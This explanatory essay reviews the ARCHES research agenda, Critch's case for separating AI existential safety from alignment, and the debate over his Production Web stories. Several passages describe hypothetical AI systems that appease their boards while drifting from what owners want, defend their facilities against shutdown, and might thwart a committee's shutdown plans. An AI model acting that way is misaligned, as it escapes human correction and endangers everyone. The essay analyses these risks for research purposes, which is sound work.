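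Single/multi control is the one category for which ARCHES describes problems but no research directions. If a company wants to shut down a large group of AI systems, a method that is safe for one may be dangerous when used on all of them at once, just as a hospital can spare one sick doctor but not every doctor on the same day. A partial shutdown may be even worse, because the systems still running may depend on those that have stopped. For example, a pilot can normally take off safely, but not if all the air traffic controllers have stopped work. Critch and Krueger leave it to future researchers to find a practical response.

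The directions with several human stakeholders depart furthest from ordinary alignment work. Direction 21 would give a committee that oversees an AI system some privacy from it. A member who suspects that the system is misaligned may hesitate to propose shutting it down, because if the proposal fails, the system might learn of it and make shutdown harder. Direction 22 would have the system model the committee's deliberations, so that it could fill in details the members would have agreed on at a much longer meeting. Critch and Krueger admit that the two directions conflict and suggest that reconciling them may be an important problem in itself.

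Critch and Krueger give two main ways that putting AI systems under the control of committees could reduce the risk of extinction. Competitors who can share control of one system have less reason to race each other to build the first. And if one group would gamble with everyone's safety to advance its own political aims, partners who do not share those aims may refuse. Both effects are plausible but uncertain. ARCHES notes that shared governance can also lead to collusion and groupthink, and that when a danger concerns everyone on a committee, each member may leave it to the others.

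The proposals become less specific as the number of people and systems grows. Preference learning could draw on many existing experiments, but Direction 26 is to work out what resources a research group would need to build prepotent AI (AI that transforms the Earth in a way nobody can stop), so that regulators know whom to audit. Researchers cannot find this out by building such systems. Critch and Krueger suggest starting with how computing power affects performance in games, which is far from an estimate for prepotent AI. They also expect that if regulators published a threshold, many groups would operate just below it, as drivers do with speed limits.

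ARCHES discusses the possible bad side effects of every research direction it includes. Critch and Krueger say that if they had kept only directions with no such effects, they would have produced "a very empty document". In Direction 7, for example, an AI system that can infer what a doctor believes may notice that she has forgotten a patient's allergy. The same ability could let a system absorb human knowledge on a huge scale, or work out what a person would have to see to believe something false.

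### Human-compatible equilibria

Direction 29, the last in ARCHES, shows what multi/multi research might look like. The goal is to find stable arrangements between humans and AI systems in which their interactions do not destroy or replace the humans.

Critch and Krueger begin with an example of an unstable arrangement. Alice runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors pay firms that specialise in getting web pages to rank highly on Google, so she hires one to design her layout. When she falls behind again, she lets the firm choose her headlines. Eventually the firm writes whole posts in her name, imitating those of more successful companies. Nobody forced Alice to stop writing. She handed the work over through a series of decisions that were each reasonable for her business.

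To study this mathematically, they use an idea called program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. In a two-player game, each player submits a computer program to act for her, and each program can read the other's code. Suppose the first player submits *P* and the second submits *Q*, and write *u*₁(*P*, *Q*) and *u*₂(*P*, *Q*) for their payoffs. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one:

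*u*₁(*P*, *Q*) ≥ *u*₁(*P′*, *Q*) for every alternative *P′*

*u*₂(*P*, *Q*) ≥ *u*₂(*P*, *Q′*) for every alternative *Q′*

This resembles a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where no player gains by changing her strategy alone. Here, however, the player considers replacing the whole agent that acts for her, as happened with Alice the writer, and the other program can read the replacement's code and respond to it.

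That last feature makes new kinds of cooperation possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Ordinary players who meet only once therefore have reason to defect. But if each player submits a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, the two programs cooperate. Neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

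People are not exact copies of one another, so this trick is of little use to them. Critch had shown in 2019 that exact copies are not necessary. In his version, each program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and uses the result to decide whether to cooperate too. A generalisation of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about self-referential proofs, allows the programs to stop and cooperate instead of reasoning about each other's reasoning forever.

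Critch and Krueger bring people in by way of a model. They define a human-compatible equilibrium, informally, as a triple (*H*, *P*, *Q*), where *H* is a human, *P* is a program that models how the human makes decisions, and *Q* is an AI system. It has to meet two conditions:

1. *P* and *Q* are in a program equilibrium.
2. The way *P* behaves with *Q* is an excellent predictor of how *H* behaves with *Q*.

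If both hold, they give some assurance that the relationship between the human and the AI system will last. The strength of that assurance depends on how far people, and the system itself, can rely on *P* as a model of *H*.

Alice's blog fails the first condition. Let *P* be a model of Alice as a writer and *Q* be Google's ranking system. Then the search-ranking firm is a *P′* that brings Alice, as the owner, more clients than *P* does, so she has a reason to switch.

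The condition is generally very demanding, since the human has to be at least as good a choice as any program that could take her place. Critch and Krueger give three reasons why she might not be. She may be too slow, she may make worse decisions, and others may trust her less because they cannot inspect her mind as they can a computer. One game that easily meets the condition is one in which the other side checks whether the player is human and pays only if she is. Critch and Krueger leave open whether this is the only kind of game in which people are irreplaceable.

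The proposed next step is to write programs that reach this kind of equilibrium without looping forever, using models of humans from cognitive science in place of real people. AI systems might eventually use such models to judge how cooperative the people around them are. This could keep people from losing their place in a highly cooperative machine economy only because nobody can prove mathematically that they are trustworthy.

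It would address only one of the three disadvantages, because a trustworthy person may still be slow. An equilibrium also doesn't guarantee a good life. Alice might keep her job because no program could do it better, and still be miserable in it. Critch and Krueger also acknowledge that research on making humans and machines interact stably will probably show how to make machines interact stably with each other. Someone could use that knowledge to build populations of AI systems that work well together but badly with humans.

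### Earlier agendas and an early reader

Critch and Krueger compare ARCHES with five earlier research agendas. Three appeared above: *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling*. The other two are *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell and colleagues, and *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Jessica Taylor and colleagues.

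ARCHES overlaps considerably with the five earlier agendas. Critch and Krueger say that the agenda from Taylor and colleagues is similar in focus to their own chapter on single/single delegation, and that reward modelling, in which a system learns from human feedback what to aim for, corresponds closely to their direction on preference learning. ARCHES mainly adds research on systems that serve several stakeholders. By their account, four of the five agendas do not directly address such systems. The exception is *Research Priorities*, whose section on law and ethics can be read as dealing with them. They also credit Leike and colleagues with discussing how users could come to trust that a system is aligned, which ARCHES does not.

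Critch and Krueger also state that none of the five agendas directly discusses existential risk, although their own descriptions show that four refer to it indirectly. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that powerful AI could "cause catastrophic damage", and cited a paper by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk. Russell and colleagues considered the danger of losing control of AI systems, which Critch and Krueger liken to prepotence. Taylor and colleagues cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in their introduction. Amodei and colleagues mentioned the long-term worries in order to set them aside. The reward-modelling agenda is the only one for which Critch and Krueger report no discussion of global catastrophe.

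The claim is fair if it means that these agendas did not name human extinction and organise their research around preventing it. It would be misleading if it suggested that they were about a different problem, because keeping superintelligence from causing catastrophic damage to humanity is, on most readings, work on existential risk.

Within a few months of ARCHES, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* took up the argument about many systems. It agrees that research on present-day safety should remain a priority, but doubts that this research will cover every existential risk. People might make self-driving cars safe, solve most or all similar problems, and still go extinct from the unanticipated side effects of AI systems "interacting in the aggregate". This restates the concern behind multi/multi delegation more plainly than ARCHES does. It establishes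 only that such an extinction is possible, and deciding what to work on also depends on how likely it is.

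## Critch's argument for separating existential safety from alignment

ARCHES organised research around delegation because it is unclear what it would mean for AI systems to be aligned with many people at once. Most people who wanted to keep AI from causing extinction still described their work as "AI safety" or "AI alignment". Critch thought using either label for this work did harm. He argued this in his September 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, and more fully that November in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. About half of his motivation for the essay was his worry that progress on alignment would not be enough to ensure existential safety.

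### Critch's definitions

Critch defines three terms that, he says, many people on the forum treated as near-synonyms:

- **AI existential safety** means preventing AI technology from posing risks to humanity that matter morally at least as much as human extinction.
- **AI safety** means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size. Existential safety is an extreme special case of it.
- **AI alignment** means getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. If the system only has to try, this is "intent alignment". If it has to succeed, this is "impact alignment".

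The first definition is wider than the one in ARCHES, which covers only extinction. For example, it would include a permanent totalitarian regime if the regime were as bad as extinction. Critch says the new definition is a bit more general and fairly close to Bostrom's idea of existential risk, but he does not explain why he widened it.

In the interview, Critch had wanted to spare people the argument over which futures are as bad as extinction, but the new definition requires them to have it. He also predicted that the term would last because its connection to existence is obvious. The connection is obvious for extinction, but less so for a world in which everyone is alive and oppressed.

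Critch had probably not changed his mind. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on the essay that he would take "AI existential safety" to mean reducing the existential risk from AI. Critch replied that he intended this meaning, but that he would also have liked to reserve "existential risk" for threats to humanity's existence and call everything equally grave an "existential-level risk". He suspected it was too late, since Bostrom's definition was already on Wikipedia.

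### Three failures compared

Suppose a self-driving car skids in the rain and hits a cyclist. The passenger wanted to get home without hurting anyone, and the car was trying to do that. In Critch's terms, the car had intent alignment but not impact alignment. The crash is a safety failure, but it does not threaten humanity's survival.

Suppose someone asks a digital assistant for the cheapest flight, and it books a more expensive one because the airline pays the assistant's maker a commission. This is a failure of alignment, because the assistant was not trying to do what its user wanted. Hardly anyone would call it a safety problem, because the user lost only some money.

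Finally, suppose that thousands of companies each have an AI system run their factories as cheaply as possible. Every system obeys its owner, and no single factory does much damage, but together the factories make the air unbreathable.

| Case | Alignment | Safety | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car hits a cyclist | The car tries but does not succeed | Failure | Not at stake |
| An assistant ignores its user | Failure | Little at stake | Not at stake |
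| Obedient systems ruin the air | Each system does what its owner asked | Failure | Failure |

The third case follows an example Critch gave the Future of Life Institute. Alice drives to work because it gets her there on time. Her exhaust does more harm in total than the drive does her good, but the harm is spread over everybody, so she bears almost none of it. Economists call such harm to other people an externality. Critch thought AI was most likely to cause extinction through externalities between systems with different designers and owners.

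The three cases overlap more than they appear to in the table. The assistant's fault would be an existential danger in a system powerful enough to run the world's food supply. The factory owners also want breathable air, so a system that truly served its owner would arguably have warned him and helped him negotiate with the others. Christiano, who considered alignment the central problem, made a similar point about AI systems that represent people's interests.

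### The case against "AI safety"

Critch told the Future of Life Institute that AI safety became a respectable subject around 2015 and 2016, thanks to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the research priorities from Russell and colleagues. People who worried about extinction then used "AI safety" as a euphemism. He was not sure this was a mistake, because computer scientists at the time found it hard to discuss any bad outcomes. But by 2020 he had often heard people say that "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety".

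The unqualified term "AI safety" misleads people. A researcher who wants to stop self-driving cars from crashing may join an AI safety group and find that its members only want to discuss superintelligence. Someone who wants to prevent extinction may see a large AI safety programme and assume that its staff are working on extinction risk, when they all work on cars.

Critch gives three reasons in the essay for not treating the two terms as synonyms:

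1. The usage will not last, because more and more people will work on AI safety in the ordinary sense.
2. Existential safety deserves direct attention, without discussions that confuse it with the safety of cars.
3. AI safety in general also deserves attention, as a goal on which people with different concerns can agree and form alliances.

Critch's third reason is that people who worry about extinction push away potential allies if they claim the word "safety" for themselves. He told the Future of Life Institute that it was counterproductive to get angry with someone for studying unfair loans when humanity might die out. He thought that both groups were held back by computer scientists' habit of describing only the benefits of their work, and that anyone who made it normal to discuss harm also made it easier to discuss extinction.

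### The case against "alignment"

Critch gives four reasons for not using "alignment" to mean existential safety:

1. This usage will not last either, and it will offend two groups of people. Those who care most about extinction think it is obviously what everyone should be discussing, and those who care most about alignment think the same of alignment.
2. Alignment is a group of well-defined technical problems that are worth solving for many reasons. It deserves a name that does not secretly mean preventing extinction.
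3. Existential safety, he claims, is also a problem that researchers can define technically. It deserves a name that does not secretly mean getting systems to do what the user asks.
4. Alignment does not automatically help humanity to survive. People who use one word for both will be slower to notice when a solution to alignment creates a new danger.

The first three are about courtesy and clear speech, and someone who thought that alignment would prevent extinction could accept them all. The fourth is a claim about the world, and at least one person had made the mistake it describes. In *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blogger admitted to having assumed, without examining the idea, that a solution to alignment would prevent an existential catastrophe. The blogger had never seen anyone question this on the Alignment Forum, and so suspected that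 many others believed it too.

In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch illustrated the fourth reason with American medical bills. A patient sees a neurologist and then receives a huge bill because nobody checked that the insurer had authorised the visit. The doctor, the clerk, the insurer and the patient could each have noticed the mistake. None of them wanted it to happen, and nobody in particular is at fault. Critch expected humanity to die of a similar failure. Companies would work hard on the kinds of safety for which the public held them responsible, and the danger would come from problems outside any one company's responsibility.

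His interviewer, Lucas Perry, suggested that a disaster involving many companies would still be a failure to solve alignment. Critch agreed, provided that "alignment" meant that AI as a whole was good for humanity as a whole. He gave three reasons for not using the word that way. First, people who write down the alignment problem usually write one function for what a human wants and another for what an AI system wants. Second, he said the concept had referred to one person and one system for decades. Third, the broad sense invites endless debate about human values. For example, if AI made some people rich very fast and others poor very fast, people would disagree about whether it was aligned.

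The second of these is weaker than it sounds. The early use that Critch cites is in a 2002 paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter on aligning an agent's values with its user's. Critch himself says that none of the later alignment work motivated by existential safety cites that paper. The paper shows that the narrow sense comes naturally to computer scientists, but it cannot have determined what later researchers meant. Yudkowsky, for example, proposed early on that AI should serve the wishes of humanity as a whole.

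### Which terms would last

Critch made several predictions about how people would use these words:

- "AI safety" would keep its everyday meaning, which covers both cars and superintelligences.
- "Alignment" would keep its narrow meaning, because technical researchers already used it that way and it matched ordinary English.
- The broad meaning of "alignment" would not catch on in technical discussion outside "a relatively cloistered community". In democracies, he argued, AI governance was already about that problem, and "humanitarian AI governance" would be a clearer name for it.
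- "AI existential safety" would become more popular and would keep roughly the meaning he gave it.

A proper test would require counting how authors used each term in 2025 and 2026, but judging from a few examples, Critch's prediction about "AI safety" looks fairly good. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which rates AI companies, included existential safety as one of several categories, alongside present-day harms. Critch had proposed this relationship between the terms, with existential safety as one part of AI safety. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasise serious risks with security implications. That fits his view that "safety" alone is too broad to indicate grave danger, although the government chose "security" rather than his term.

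Critch's predictions about "alignment" have been less accurate. In 2023, Burden and colleagues still allowed for both senses of the word, so the broad one had survived in academic writing. "Humanitarian AI governance" does not seem to have caught on. But Burden and colleagues define AI existential safety in almost the same way as Critch's essay, so the term and its wider meaning had lasted at least three years among people already interested in the subject.

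### Governance demands

If alignment research does not reliably help humanity to survive, computer scientists who want to prevent extinction need something else to do. Critch proposes that they prepare for "governance demands", his term for social and political pressures on companies to make AI have, or not have, certain effects on society. Examples include "AI technology should be fair" and "AI technology should not lead to human extinction." Governance demands differ from consumer demands, which come from customers who want a product.

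Research can help in roughly four steps:

1. Researchers anticipate a demand that is likely to arise in the next 10 to 30 years.
2. They begin to publish methods for meeting it.
3. The demand now looks reasonable, so legislators or professional bodies find it easier to turn it into a rule. Critch calls this legitimising the demand.
4. Companies use the methods to comply. Each one that does so weakens the claim of the others that compliance is impossible.

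Suppose the public wants banks to explain why a program refused someone a loan. If the necessary methods are ten years of research away, companies can say that nobody knows how to do this, whether or not they have tried. If the methods are a year away or already exist, that excuse is much harder to maintain. Critch adds that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because then nobody could trust claims that a demand is feasible. He considers developing methods that make such demands feasible the most important kind of work a computer scientist can do for existential safety.

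The theory applies best when technical difficulty is what delays a rule. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, commented that technical difficulty is often not the cause. Medical equipment makers already have to document every step of development, and a regulator can inspect the records and keep a product off the market. In his view, governments could impose the same duties on developers of powerful AI without any new research. He therefore ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did, and argued for work on problems with no low-tech solution, such as corrigibility.

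Holtman's example shows that some useful rules need no technical breakthrough, but not that a regulator could judge the contents of the records. A medical inspector can compare a scanner's results with what doctors find, but nobody can test whether a system will cause extinction by running it and observing the result. For the same reason, Critch's theory is less convincing for his most important example. Researchers can publish a method that makes loan decisions fairer, but it is hard to see what they could publish to show that the demand not to cause extinction is feasible.

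Daniel Filan objected that the essay treated demands for regulation as good by default, when many are unjust or useless. For instance, large companies may influence a regulator to write rules that are lenient towards them and strict towards new competitors. Filan also disputed Critch's praise for the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's law on personal data, arguing that a law that gives the EU control over companies does not necessarily serve Europeans.

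Critch replied that he valued the law because it had started governments deciding what companies may let their systems work out about people, and they could improve the rules later. Similarly, he valued research on fairness because it got technical researchers thinking about the subject, even if it had not yet found the best definition. He thought this mattered because people fight less when things are fair. He accepted Filan's conclusion that researchers should support only demands that are in fact legitimate.

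### Scores for ten research areas

In 2020, Critch applied his view to ten existing areas of AI research and gave each one several scores out of 10. He calls the scores "entirely subjective" and says he made them with essentially no deference to other researchers.

| Research area | Aim | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
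| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keep systems working when conditions change | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Agent foundations | Find the basic mathematics of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several systems that interact | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 |
| Preference learning | Learn what people want in a form a system can use | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stop systems from doing damage on the way to a goal | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
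| Human–robot interaction | Improve how people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning clear to people | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Fairness | Make a system's decisions fair | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Computational social choice | Combine individual wishes into group decisions | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Accountability | Hold people responsible for what their systems do | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 |

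Helpfulness takes into account that other people may use the results for purposes that are unrelated to existential safety or harm it. Educational value is what a researcher who cares about existential safety would learn from working in the area. Neglect compares technical progress with what Critch thought necessary, so an area can attract a lot of excitement and still be neglected. The figures for 2030 were forecasts.

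Preference learning and robustness get the lowest scores for helpfulness because companies need both to sell anything. Critch expected companies to use preference learning mainly to model consumers well enough to sell them products and show them advertisements. He told the Future of Life Institute that there was no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would forget to make their products robust. Progress in these areas would bring powerful systems to market sooner and leave governments less time to agree on treaties. His prediction about commercial interest has held up well, since OpenAI used preference learning to train ChatGPT, which it released two years later.

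Critch knew that his argument would be unwelcome on a forum devoted to alignment, and apologised to anyone he had offended. He said he had felt a similar worry in 2011, when he came to believe that deep learning would take off and that making it safe would take a lot of alignment research. AI researchers told him then that it was too soon to think about alignment. He thought alignment researchers were now saying the same about what he called "AI civility", the work of fitting many systems safely into society.

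Agent foundations gets only 3 for helpfulness but 8 for educational value, the highest in the table. To explain its importance, Critch supposes that people hand a task to an AI system a million times, and that any one of these handoffs could lead to extinction. If *p* is the average chance that each handoff is safe, the chance that all of them are safe is *p*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. For this to reach even 55%, *p* must be at least 99.99994%. Nobody can reach such confidence without understanding very well how agents make decisions. But the same understanding could help advertisers control public opinion, or help someone build a decision-making system that endangers humanity.

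A score of 3 can therefore mean that an area makes little difference or that it could do both great good and great harm. A reader who reviewed the essay under the name Raemon pointed out that the table does not distinguish between the two. The difference would matter to someone choosing which area to work in.

Side-effect minimisation scores 4 because, in Critch's view, it concentrated on accidents that hurt a system's own users. He thought harm to outsiders was harder to prevent, especially when two systems cause it by interacting and legal responsibility is hard to assign. Human–robot interaction scores higher because it makes researchers think about real people and their weaknesses, although some researchers have studied how robots can deceive people. Fairness gets the same score as human–robot interaction, partly because it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone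 a say.

Critch gave computational social choice a 7 because he expected AI to speed up the economy until people could no longer monitor it. Algorithms would then have to help keep other algorithms accountable to human wellbeing, and somebody would have to work out whose wishes the algorithms should follow. He thought it would be a terrible idea to leave that question to future AI systems, because people who hadn't studied it themselves couldn't tell whether the answers were reasonable.

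Accountability shares the top score of 8, although the link between the research and its benefit is quite indirect. Critch compares AI companies with drug companies, which need permission to make synthetic viruses and must follow standard safety procedures and let outsiders inspect them. He wrote in 2020 that a company could develop almost any algorithm in a private laboratory without comparable oversight. He hoped that researchers who disliked unaccountable programs would come to dislike unaccountable companies too.

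Critch also gave interpretability an 8. It helps developers avoid misjudging their own systems, and it could let rival companies or countries check each other's systems before they sign an agreement. But he expected companies to want it badly, because developers who understand a system can improve it faster. He gave robustness a 1 for much the same reason. He said he might become less enthusiastic about interpretability if most of the work came to serve commercial or military purposes. By his own reasoning, the 8 applied to 2020 and should fall as companies take up the subject.

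### Objections to the low scores

Christiano questioned the score for robustness, which assumes that a company releases a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level. If that level is 99%, better research leads to an earlier release, but the product still fails one time in a hundred. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Research that makes reliability easier to achieve would then lead them to release more reliable products. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in decisions about real-world technology that he could treat it as the only factor.

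Neither of them offered data. Critch's assumption suits an industry with a fixed legal standard, such as aviation, but is less suited to chatbots because companies sell chatbots that still make plenty of mistakes.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for his Alignment Newsletter, started from Critch's own theory of governance demands and argued that the public usually demands something vague, such as fairness. To meet the demand, researchers have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, train a system to behave that way, and make sure it still does so when conditions change. The second step uses methods very close to preference learning, and the third is robustness. Another commenter, Nisan, added that better alignment methods might legitimise a demand that companies stop selling products that do things nobody wants.

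This is a serious problem for the scores, because it suggests that the two areas at the bottom of the table supply much of what Critch wanted from the areas at the top. If he answered that companies will develop these methods anyway, that would be a point about neglect, which he scores separately. The low helpfulness scores would then depend almost entirely on his claim that the research speeds up deployment.

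Shah thought the underlying disagreement was about the relative size of the risks. He had put the chance of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at 10% if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing about it. He attributed that fairly low figure to the same commercial incentives that Critch described, but he was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope with the other risks.

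## The dispute over whether aligned AI systems could still cause extinction

The distinction between "AI existential safety" and "alignment" is real only if humanity could solve alignment, in the narrow sense, and still go extinct because of AI.

Critch's November 2020 essay contained no concrete story of how aligned AI systems could cause extinction. He supplied several the next spring in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" describes a world with several AI-enabled powers instead of one. Paul Christiano, who had already questioned the 2020 essay, argued with Critch at length in the comments.

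### Robust agent-agnostic processes

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is one that tends to play out in a group regardless of which members carry out which steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to divert that friend alone.

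Critch thinks the same may be true of AI. Aligning or shutting down one system or company might not stop a dangerous process, because others would take over its role. Changing the rules under which they all interact could be easier. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped him with the concept and commented as tkgilbert, explained that such processes are easier to understand by looking at a market's structure than at the choices of particular firms. He would ask, for example, whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether industry is likely to capture its regulator.

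Critch expects a robust process to have a control loop, meaning feedback that keeps it on course. In a market, competitive pressure provides this feedback, since slow producers lose business to fast ones regardless of who runs them. A robust process can also be good for people. Critch endorses a proposal by Clark and Hadfield for market-like competition to supply AI regulation, which he hopes could keep pace with the technology.

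### The Production Web

The main story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* fills in the economic displacement that ARCHES had listed as risk type 2b:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into software that advises managers, who find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that automate their decisions work faster and negotiate better deals. The others must follow or fall behind.
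3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another, and with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One of these companies develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.
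5. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail and can learn little from audits.
6. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show in court that the companies harm consumers. Even the boards cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
7. People become certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down.
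8. The companies use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then varies the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate quickly enough to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules, which boom. Stricter countries eventually relax their rules or lose importance. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. A much faster version begins with automated trading organisations, which win the public over within a year by giving away houses and food.

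Critch wrote every version of the story to end in extinction, so the versions illustrate what it would mean for a process to be robust but don't show that this process exists in real economies. One reader, who had every researcher they mentored study the post, still found its assumption of efficiency unconvincing, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel.

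Critch also describes a "flash war", in which two countries each build a system to detect attacks and commit themselves to annihilating any attacker. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether a machine gives the order to retaliate or an officer does so under standing instructions. The underlying process is that each country deters major threats by making major threats of its own.

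### What an aligned company would do

Christiano had given what he called a standard argument for alignment in his comments on Critch's 2020 essay. Systems much more competent than humans might try to do things that nobody wants, and this would be less likely if developers could control what their systems try to do. He saw two obvious ways to extend the solution from one person to many. Firms and governments could use the same methods as individuals, and systems that each represented one person could deal with one another in markets or democracies. Aligned systems might also help people negotiate and draft agreements. He agreed that many important problems would remain, but wanted to know which of them needed technical research.

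Critch replied that making every individual more powerful does not automatically make society healthier, and might only bring a destructive outcome closer. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users. Other people would need to be able to see what a system was doing and that it was beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he expected the system's arrival to cause political conflict and more competitive pressure.

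The Production Web was meant to make this concrete, and Christiano asked when an aligned company in the story would begin to act against its shareholders. He argued that such a company would also automate, join the network of trades and produce about as efficiently as its rivals. Competition forces companies to produce a lot, he said, but it does not determine who benefits from the output. An aligned chief executive would surely tell the board where things were heading, and if oxygen were running out, aligned systems would work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity for their factories.

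Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought the systems in the stories were simply misaligned with their owners. She accepted that having many systems could create extra technical problems. Systems that serve different users might together ruin a shared resource, and an aligned system might have to compete with unaligned ones that devote no resources to safety. But she did not think the stories illustrated either problem.

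Critch answered by describing how a company's board might lose touch with its automated chief executive. At first, the two meet regularly for what he calls "alignment check-ins". The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to proceed. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining between boards, because each system has followed its instructions.

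Christiano called such a system "a paradigm example of being misaligned". It keeps the board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants. He argued that a system that takes its owner's property and will not return it on request is misaligned, even if daily supervision would have prevented this.

### How much of the dispute is about the word "aligned"

Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree. A system might be aligned enough for its owner to keep using it, then gradually become less aligned, with the owner's consent at each step. Christiano was willing to talk about degrees, but he objected that the systems in the story could serve their owners much better, knew it, and did not care. That would put them very low on any scale of alignment.

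Under the definition of intent alignment in Critch's own essay, Christiano is right that the systems are misaligned at the end of the story. By step 7 the owners want the companies to stop, and the companies' defences prevent it. A system trying to do what its owner wanted would not defend a factory against her. It is less clear whether the systems are misaligned at the check-ins, since an employee who warns her employer, is told to carry on and then obeys has not been disloyal. But Critch still has to explain how systems that behave like that employee come to defend factories against their owners. He attributes the change to a gradual loss of alignment, which alignment research is supposed to prevent.

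"What the owner wants" is also ambiguous. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the society in which its shareholders live, so a system that maximises the price of someone's shares may leave her worse off. Critch and Christiano would agree that she is worse off, but Critch would count this as evidence that serving owners is not enough, while Christiano could reply that the system has misunderstood what its owner wants.

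A further comment offered a small model of the middle ground. Suppose that two AI systems each maximise

*U* = 0.9 × (human values) + 0.1 × (control of resources)

and that their training has taught them to play Nash equilibria. Suppose also that the only equilibrium is ruthless competition that makes the Earth uninhabitable. Each system is then mostly aligned, yet together they are lethal. The commenter doubted that this would happen with systems that choose actions by predicting what humans would approve of, since humans would not approve of that competition. The model shows that near-alignment may not be enough, but says nothing about perfectly aligned systems.

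### Disagreements about the facts

Other parts of the dispute do not depend on how people use the word "aligned". One concerns the cost of looking after people. Critch feared that organisations whose only aim is to acquire more resources would outcompete those that care about anything else. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He gave an example in which the average owner reinvests 99% of her income and someone who spends more on human welfare reinvests 95%. He estimated that the second person's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

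If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income reinvested, the fall is even smaller. Her share at the end, as a fraction of her share at the start, is

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

so she loses about 31%. Christiano added that taxes already move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. The calculation is persuasive if concern for humans costs only some consumption. It would not apply if the main cost were slower decisions. If human supervision halved a company's growth rate, the same formula would leave it with only 1% of its original share.

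Critch agreed that supporting humans would be a small burden in the long run but worried about small advantages early on. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Inside A, a subculture comes to value efficiency and power above everything. It makes A more productive, so B, to keep up, allows a similar subculture to grow. The two subcultures then cooperate more easily than A and B do, because they share one simple aim. For this last step, Critch drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than groups with mixed values.

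Christiano asked for an example. He questioned why American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate better with each other than the two countries do, since a manufacturer that gave its discoveries to foreign rivals would fall behind one that sold them. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. The biggest gap in his argument is that he did not show why companies that could make this bargain would be unable to make one to keep their owners alive.

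The dispute also covers whether governments would act to prevent extinction. Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, noted that a handful of powers controlled much of the world economy and even more of the AI and computing industries. He argued that they already regulate companies and invade small countries for far less serious reasons. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. There are few enough of these powers to bargain with one another, and they are rich enough to accept a large cost. Shulman acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

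Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humans died out this century. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a takeover by a single power. The 10% estimate was not conditional on researchers having solved alignment, so it does not measure how much risk he thought would remain if they had. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment between each system and its user would remove "a supermajority of the risk".

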